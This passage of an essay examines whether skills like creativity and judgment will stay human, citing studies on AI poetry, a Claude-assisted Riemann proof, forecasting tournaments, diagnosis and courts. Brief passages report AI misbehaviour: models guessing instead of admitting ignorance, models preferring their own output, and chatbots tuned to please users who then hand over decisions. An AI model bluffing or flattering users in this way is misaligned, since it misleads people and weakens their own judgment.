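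Recently, even predictions that machines would not acquire a skill soon have done badly. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) expected much too little progress. AI researchers did better but also expected too little, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

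Forecasters do not always expect too little of AI. As Todd says, most of them were right that it would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. Some forecasts of what AI would be able to do were also good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent, against an actual score of 40.7. The median forecast was 12.6 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. People who follow the field can apparently predict its progress about a year ahead, but plans for human standing require forecasts over a much longer period.

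Someone who starts work at 20 in 2026 and retires at 65 needs her skills to hold their value until 2071. Hofstadter's guess about chess lasted 18 years, Levy and Murnane's claim about left turns lasted about 16, and Frey and Osborne's claims about creativity and social skill lasted about ten. Dreyfus's doubts about everyday language lasted more than half a century, and Moravec's observation is still mostly true after 38 years. So some items on these lists last a working life, but nobody has been good at picking them out in advance. Frey and Osborne listed dexterity, creativity and social skill side by side in 2013, and could not have known that dexterity would outlast the other two.

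These famous cases are too few and too selective to show how often such predictions fail. They do show that an expert's inability to imagine how a machine could do something is weak evidence that no machine will. Basing human standing on an ability requires a better reason to think machines will never have it, and most lists of human-only skills don't include one.

### Why people keep redrawing the list

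Turing thought wishful thinking was part of the explanation. He wrote that people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like to be *necessarily* superior, because then they could not lose their commanding position. He expected intellectuals to feel this most strongly, since they value thinking more than others do.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, tested a related idea in *The AI Effect* (2023) through five studies with 5,111 participants. They had noticed that conversations about AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, would drift towards what AI still couldn't do.

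*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study in which 200 people rated the abilities of humans and AI on 20 human attributes. The ratings for humans and AI were close on ten "shared" attributes, such as using language, using logic and remembering things, and far apart on ten "distinctive" ones, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did.

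The other studies tested rival explanations. One examined whether the effect came from reading about any non-human thing in human terms, and another whether participants were giving the answers the researchers seemed to want. In the last study, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

Santoro and Monin expected people to rate the attributes that AI shares as less essential to being human, but those ratings, including the one for logic, did not fall. People did rate the attributes AI seemed to lack as more essential. Simmons quotes Monin as expecting employers to want interpersonal skills more and more. That may be right, but ratings given just after reading an article are weak evidence of whom employers will hire.

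The researchers ran the studies before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened, and what will happen as AI comes to share more of the attributes seen as distinctively human. Turing's list gives some idea of what could happen, since it included "use words properly" in 1950, and by the time of these studies people thought AI had the attribute "using language". Humour, morality and love appear as things machines lack on both Turing's list and the one from these studies.

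The "distinctive" attributes in these studies are, by design, those people believe AI lacks. If the experiment is repeated in 2040 with a new survey, it will use a new list of attributes, and participants may well consider those essential too. How strongly people feel that an ability is central to being human is therefore weak evidence of whether machines will acquire it.

Because such a list can be revised, it is also a poor basis for a promise. Suppose a government had told school-leavers in 2013 that creative and social skills would keep them secure. In 2023 it could have made its list accurate again by removing online customer service and commercial illustration and adding work done in person. That revision would have come too late for people who had already spent ten years becoming illustrators.

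## Can AI do creative work?

Turing's 1950 list included doing "something really new", and creativity is the C in Loaiza and Rigobon's EPOCH. To test whether machines are creative, we need a definition that does not settle the matter in advance. The usual one comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who defined a creative idea in *The Creative Mind* (1990) as one that is new, surprising and valuable. In practice, researchers mostly measure novelty and value.

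Boden distinguished three ways of reaching creative ideas. People combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, like a poet who compares a marriage to a leaking boat. They explore a style or theory within its existing rules, as Bach did whenever he wrote another fugue. Or they transform the rules, as mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new geometries. Transformation is the hardest of these to test, because a change of rules may look like a mistake for decades.

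### Poems and prose in blind comparisons

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, tested whether AI can explore known styles. They gave each of 1,634 people ten poems, five by a well-known poet such as Chaucer or Plath and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. People identified the source correctly 46.6 percent of the time, slightly below chance. Another 696 people rated the poems and, on the whole, preferred ChatGPT's. Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's poems were easier to follow, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence. Few of these readers were experts, so the result may reflect popular taste more than the quality of the poems.

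Trained readers were harder to please. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduates of leading American writing programmes and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The readers were 28 people with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated members of the public. They compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

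At first the models had only instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors, training it further on each author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures in the "instructions only" column are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Instructions only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
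| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| Trained readers, closeness of style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closeness of style | 51% | 80% |

Fine-tuning removed the clichés that the trained readers had disliked. An AI detector flagged 97 percent of the passages before fine-tuning and 3 percent afterwards. The median cost was $81 per author, about 0.3 percent of what the human writers would charge for a novel-length manuscript, although that figure excludes the work of turning raw passages into a book.

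The human writers were also imitating other authors, so the study did not compare AI with people writing in their own voices. The researchers also specified what each passage should contain. A machine that can write a convincing new page in Rushdie's style has explored that style very well, but Rushdie had to create it first. On the other hand, the models date from 2024, and extra training that typically cost less than $100 per author reversed the experts' verdict.

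### Music that few people can identify and few people play

The French streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries. Respondents heard two AI tracks and one human track, and 97 percent failed to identify all three correctly. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would have done better, getting all three right one time in eight. As with the poems, people seem to have had firm but mistaken ideas about what a machine's work is like.

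Deezer's listening figures suggest that few people want to hear AI tracks again, a question that test did not cover. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads at the peak in June. Yet such tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, according to the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026). Up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, which probably means that bots played the tracks, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. If that proportion still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up less than half a percent of all streams.

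The gap between AI tracks' share of uploads and their share of streams is a poor measure of their quality. Uploads include only new tracks, while streams cover the whole catalogue, and most new songs by unknown humans get hardly any plays either. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, and Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) attributes the low share of streams to the company's own measures. A fairer test would take AI and human tracks that unknown artists uploaded on the same day, recommend both equally, and see which ones people played again.

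### Research ideas that looked better than they were

Carrying out a research idea is a better check on its value than taste. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues at Stanford recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Some wrote new research ideas, and others reviewed these alongside a language model's ideas without knowing the source of each. The reviewers rated the model's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

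The follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), assigned ideas at random to 43 expert researchers. Each spent more than 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, which other experts then reviewed blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in average score, on a ten-point scale:

| What reviewers scored | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
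| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ones, rating them 6.00 against 4.83. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored lower, at 4.13 against 4.78, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

The results differ because reviewers read proposals in one case and finished papers in the other. Reviewers of a proposal can recognise novelty, but they can only guess whether the idea will work and so how valuable it is, and a striking proposal can be easy to believe in. A finished paper shows whether the idea worked, and reviewers also hold it to a higher standard of rigour. That standard applied to the human ideas too, yet three of their four scores hardly changed, which suggests that the AI ideas had benefited more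 from the guessing.

Forty-three projects is a small sample, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model that had no chance to test them. Researchers normally drop most of their ideas after a week of poor results. AI agents can now run experiments too, so they could do the same, although *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* still lists revising ideas based on results as an open problem.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compare the kinds of research idea that people and language models have. They started from 11,683 published papers and identified the four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired each one. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked for a new idea. Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas began from a need to connect separate strands of work, which is Boden's combining,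 compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. People more often set out to explain something, measure it, or deal with a risk of failure.

The set-up may account for part of this difference. The prompt instructed the models to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages connecting them, while the human authors knew far more about their fields than anyone could learn from eight abstracts. The combinations were not necessarily shallow, either. The software that labelled the ideas flagged 21 percent of one small model's ideas as superficial stitching, but only 0.1 percent of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model.

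### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

In mathematics, a computer can check whether an idea works. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them with very little human guidance.

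On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. Those points determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. Three months earlier, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis.

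The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. A rival draft of about 940 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, is still unfinished.

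Most of what anyone knows about who did what comes from Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The timeline starts with one of OpenAI's October results, which used a method related to an older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov dealt with a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in which, roughly speaking, polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His argument depends on how many times over a function vanishes at a point, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers.

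Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a toy version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one. There they tried to imitate Stepanov's repeated vanishing with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using a chain of √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge counts tens of such contributions and writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

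Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, and Claude supplied much of the invention needed to complete it. Anthropic sells Claude, so an employee's account calls for some care, though mathematicians do not usually give away credit for the most famous theorem in their subject.

In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had explained that people prized the problem because a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In Boden's terms, he expected transformation or an exceptional combination. The proof clearly combines ideas from different areas. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is still too long and too rough for anyone to tell whether it also contains a new type of mathematics.

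Some critics doubt its value for that reason. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight they can share, which a formal proof nobody understands doesn't do. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao wants his profession to give less credit for proving a theorem first and more for explaining, refereeing and improving proofs.

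This is a sensible view of what mathematics is for, and it gives people a permanent place as the audience, but it does not show that they will be needed to write the explanations. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language. It is unfinished and leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved, but he wrote it in a couple of days with the help of Claude and two other AI systems.

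### Penrose's argument that insight is not computable

Roger Penrose gave a reason why no machine could ever have mathematical insight, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take any system of axioms and rules, F, that a computer could apply and that covers ordinary arithmetic. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then there is a true sentence, G, that F cannot prove. Penrose's argument then runs roughly like this:

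1. Suppose that F captures everything a mathematician can come to see is true.
2. She can see that her own methods are sound, and therefore that F is consistent.
3. So she can see that G is true.
4. F cannot prove G, so F does not capture everything she can see.

The same reasoning applies to any F, so no computer program could match her insight. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

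Critics mostly attack the second step. Gödel showed that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional itself. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But a system that described her whole mathematical mind would be enormously complicated, and she might not recognise it as hers or be able to check its consistency. Good mathematicians have trusted inconsistent systems before, as Gottlob Frege did until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors and that his argument concerns what they can see in principle. Most logicians who have written about the argument remain unconvinced.

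The Riemann proof does not refute Penrose. Rubinstein's checks show that the theorem follows from Lean's three standard axioms, so it is not one of the truths that such a system cannot prove. A program that listed every possible Lean proof, shortest first, would eventually have found a proof, though not in any useful amount of time. Penrose never denied that computers could prove theorems this way.

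The recent results do undermine his argument as protection for mathematicians. Most of OpenAI's manuscripts began with a single prompt, so it is much harder to claim that a person supplied the non-computable insight and the machine only the calculation. Someone could still say that about Alpöge and Claude. But even if people have an insight that no machine can share, much new mathematics evidently doesn't need it.

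Mathematicians do not rely on such insight to trust Lean, either. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That formal proof assumes set theory, so the assurance about one formal system comes from another.

### Sameness, borrowed ideas and the choice of problems

The best evidence for a remaining human advantage concerns variety. Si's team had their model write 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were left after they removed the duplicates. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers made time either a river or a weaver. The sameness can carry over to people who use the models. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found that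 writers given story ideas by AI wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike.

A person who had to produce 4,000 ideas would start repeating himself too, so the fair comparison is between one model and 4,000 people. Some of the sameness comes from how people use AI. More than a billion people use it, and if most of them send similar requests to the same few models, their work will probably converge however good the models become. This isn't a lasting limit on machines, because any publisher who wants variety can do what Chakrabarty and colleagues did when they fine-tuned one model 30 times to produce 30 distinct styles. All 30 copied existing styles, though, and nobody has shown that the method can produce a style that is both new and good.

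Models also still borrow a lot of their ideas. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that recent models reused existing ideas in research tasks. These were the best systems available, so old software doesn't explain the finding, but Epoch AI gives no reason to expect the same of future models.

One possible explanation is that mathematical proofs can be checked quickly, so a model can learn from thousands of failures, whereas Si's experts needed more than 100 hours to find out whether one research idea was any good. If this is right, originality will come more slowly wherever testing is slow or people disagree about what counts as success. Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI has overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Williams thinks models might solve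 the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

People also still choose most of the problems. Riemann posed his hypothesis, the Clay Mathematics Institute made it a Millennium Prize problem in 2000, and Alpöge had planned to work on it since he was a student. Choosing well partly means predicting which question will lead to new work in a subject, and machines may come to predict that better than people.

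The other part is deciding which answers are worth having. People will keep that decision as software improves because they control the computers and can choose what the machines work on, not because of their talent. For the results of October and November 2026, the people with that control were employees of two companies.

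## Can AI exercise judgment when the facts are unclear?

People use the word "judgment" for at least three different things. When an 84-year-old patient has a shadow on her lung, her doctor has to estimate how likely it is to be cancer, help her weigh the chance of a few more years against a hard operation, and answer for the decision if it goes wrong.

Researchers can score estimates, because a biopsy will show whether the shadow was cancer. They have no correct answer to score weighing against. They can check whether a machine weighs things consistently, as the law requires, or as most patients would, but these standards can conflict, and researchers can't choose between them by experiment. Answering for a decision can't be scored, because it isn't a performance. When Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say that AI makes judgment more valuable, they mean weighing, and they call estimating "prediction".

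### Forecasting against the best people

Forecasting tournaments are a clean test of estimating because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. The website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting bots compete with ten "Pros", people it selected for their excellent forecasting records. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026.

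In the spring 2026 round, as Metaculus describes it, the Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see what the Pros thought. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the bot team by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not get a bot picked. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

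100 × ln(p_bots / p_Pros)

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. Zero means the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for every round with Pros. The right-hand column below is calculated from those averages and is approximate.

| Round | Bot team's score | How much less probability the bots gave to what happened |
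|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | 0.3% |

The Pros' leads in the last two rounds are small enough to be luck. Individual Pros still did well in the summer, when four of the ten beat every bot. In the spring, the Pros outscored the bot team on 64 percent of the questions, usually by a little, but when they lost, it was sometimes by much more.

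A separate test, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, where looking up a long data series helps less.

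The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, which employs many of the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with people as they were in 2024. The company has a business to protect, but its objection is a good one. The Metaculus rounds don't have this problem, because their Pros forecast the same questions in the same season as the bots. In those rounds, too, the Pros and the bots finished close to level.

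Some doubters have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026) says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they are now close, though he has since worked with a company that builds AI forecasters.

The Pros are ten of the best forecasters Metaculus could find, so even if they had won every round, a plan that depends on ordinary people estimating better than machines would have failed here.

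A tournament can also use only questions that eventually get a clear answer. Metaculus threw out 30 of its 327 spring questions, and one of the 100 it had given the Pros didn't count because it was too ambiguously worded to settle. Much of what managers and ministers decide also never gets a clear answer. Nobody will ever establish what would have happened if a government had not closed the schools, so nobody can say for certain whether a person or a machine estimated it better.

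### Diagnosis with little information

Medical tests have produced similar results, though there is less agreement about the details. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, first released in late 2024 and later extended, Brodeur and colleagues gave written records from nearly 80 real emergency patients to one of OpenAI's o1 models and to two experienced doctors. Other doctors marked the diagnoses without knowing whose they were. At triage, when the records contained the least information, the model was right or very nearly right about two thirds of the time and the doctors about half the time. The gap shrank as test results came in, so the model's lead was largest when the facts were least clear, which is when people usually say human judgment matters most.

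In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) took 304 difficult published cases and revealed only a short summary of each, so the doctor or machine had to ask questions and order tests. Microsoft's best set-up diagnosed 85.5 percent of cases correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20 percent. The real gap is surely smaller, because the doctors could not consult colleagues, books or search engines, as they would have with a patient this puzzling.

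Throughout, the model worked only from written information. A doctor in a real emergency department also notices that the patient is grey and sweating, which the model could use only after somebody had noticed it and typed it in.

### Choosing what to try next

A researcher who doesn't know the answer has to decide which experiment is most likely to teach her something. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run could use a single high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

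The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding AI under the same limits. They used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts on seven tasks (95 percent confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37). It refused the eighth task. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of computing time, have been doubling only about every 15 months.

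The models were weaker than the best human experts at accounting for random variation in results. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied between runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for ideas with a component that didn't exist in the literature, and found none in 540 of the models' submissions and none from the human experts.

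Every task came with a quick, reliable score, which researchers seldom have in real work. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts had worked with a score. Still, the drop is consistent with what happens when AI does ordinary office work.

The research group Epoch AI has been testing whether AI could do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an October round in *The Epoch Brief*, with six models and 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the graders applied the standards they expect of human work and that the best models earned 65 percent of the marks. Hong (2026) followed in November with newer models in *How good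 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none of the six met the standard for an employee on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent.

How the models failed is more informative than their scores. They tended to stay with their first attempt, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. These are failures of judgment in the everyday sense. An employee who can't tell that a colleague's draft is better than her own needs a supervisor, even if she writes quickly. But these results come from one small organisation marking a handful of tasks to its own taste, and Anthropic's best score rose 17 points between the October and November rounds.

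Models also still have trouble telling good research plans from bad ones without carrying them out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance and an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't show whether the researchers were right.

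Good judgment also includes knowing when you don't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that also measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer, and a lawyer who did the same would soon lose clients. That figure excludes the questions the model answered correctly, and it knew more facts than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2.

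Basing a plan on this weakness would be a mistake, however. The same firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4 percent. A model can lower its rate by declining to answer more often, so the low figure isn't proof of wisdom, but it does show that bluffing is not inherent in the technology.

### An AI on the bench

Judges have to reconcile rules, precedents and the people in front of them, so courts are a natural place to study weighing. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago (2025) repeated an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had 31 US federal judges decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

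The defendant's character influenced the judges, although it was legally irrelevant, and the precedent had no detectable effect on them. Yet their written reasons discussed precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting it to decide more like a judge, and none worked.

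*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up study, gave GPT-5 a car accident case in which the main issue was which state's law applied. GPT-5 always reached the result the study counted as legally correct. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case in an earlier experiment reached it 52 percent of the time.

If a judge's job is to apply the law, the machine did it better. Two people with the same case should get the same result, and a litigant whose face or history puts the judge off gains most from a court that ignores both. In this experiment, sympathy for some defendants, however humane it sounds, meant that unsympathetic defendants did worse under the same law. The judges also gave reasons that left out what had influenced them, which is troubling.

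On another view, strictness is a flaw. Legislators can't foresee every case, so they leave judges room to avoid results that nobody intended. The precedent in the war crimes case was weak, so an experienced judge may have been right to give it little weight, even though a student or GPT-4o treated it as binding. Courts also sometimes have to abandon bad precedents. The US Supreme Court would not have ended school segregation in 1954 if it had followed its own 1896 decision.

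The experiments can't show which of these views is right, because they measure how far each judge departed from the law, not whether the departure was wise. Someone who wants discretion from a court could also ask for a machine that exercises it. GPT-4o didn't do this when prompted, but it is a 2024 model, and the results don't suggest that later models can't learn to. The harder question is who would decide how merciful the machine should be. Thousands of judges now make that choice separately, and a defendant can hope for a different judge on appeal. If every courtroom used the same model, whoever set its instructions would make the choice for everyone.

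### Does a person add anything to the machine?

Contrary to a common reply to results like these, a person and a machine together do not always beat either one alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. Adding the AI helped where people had been better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse where the AI had been better. Combining the two tended to hurt performance on tasks that involved making a decision and improve it on tasks that involved creating something.

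Those systems are old, but the pattern makes sense with any technology. You can improve on a better adviser only if you know when it is wrong, and if you could tell that reliably, you would probably be the better adviser.

Newer studies give mixed results, and the differences mostly come from how people and machines share the work:

- **Members of the public with a chatbot.** Bean and colleagues (2026), in a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people without them. They often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from those they received.
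- **Doctors with a faulty adviser.** Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT, and slipped errors into half of the cases for one group. That group scored about 73 percent, against 85 for the group with sound advice, even though all the doctors had had training in using AI.
- **Clinicians with a safety net.** Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose software warned them about possible mistakes made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records.
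- **Radiologists with a sorter.** In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which reported its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. Among some 106,000 women, slightly fewer cancers came to light between screenings than with the usual two readers, and radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do.

The Swedish result is the best of these for patients and ambiguous for radiologists. They remained part of a better system, but it took a little over half as much of their time.

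In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a chess match in Spain in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method of working with the machine could beat a stronger player with a worse method. For some years, writers on the future of work used these teams as their favourite example.

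As chess engines kept improving, a person could rarely do better by overruling them. In 2017 an engine playing without human help won a tournament that human-computer teams had also entered. Correspondence chess still lets players use engines, and almost all games in its top events are now draws. Human help had clearly added something for about twenty years.

People may keep contributing to teams with machines for much longer in medicine or management than they did in chess, because chess has fixed rules and a definite winner. But the fact that they contribute today is no evidence that they will continue to.

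### Losing the skill by handing it over

So far the threat to capacity-based plans has come from machines getting better, but these plans can also fail because people lose skills. A person who delegates a task stops practising it and may then lose the skill that was supposed to make her worth keeping.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, found signs of this among 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the months after.

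A fall of six percentage points is large, but the study was observational. The two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and the doctors may have been busier. If the software did cause the drop, it did so within a few months, in specialists who had each done more than 2,000 of these procedures. Trainees who have always had the software might never acquire the skill.

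Whether losing a skill matters depends partly on whether the machine is always available. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, and reasonably don't regard them as disempowered. But losing a skill does reduce people's leverage. If a hospital's doctors can no longer do a task themselves, the hospital depends on its software supplier, and the doctors can't credibly threaten to take the work back. A supervisor who has lost the skill also can't catch the machine's mistakes.

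In a related study, Sharma and colleagues used an automated system that protected users' privacy to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really her own, or acting against her own values. In some, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's replies word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

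Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Among users who left feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why.

The researchers looked at single conversations, so they couldn't see whether anybody got worse at writing to a partner over a year, and they mostly measured the potential for harm. Their findings therefore aren't evidence that people are losing the ability to judge. The most worrying finding for human judgment is that users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average one. A company that trains its chatbot to please people in the moment could therefore end up encouraging them to hand over decisions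 they would have made better themselves. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the company at least knows about the problem.

### Answering for a decision

In 2022 a man whose grandmother had died asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after his trip. When he took the airline to a Canadian tribunal, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him.

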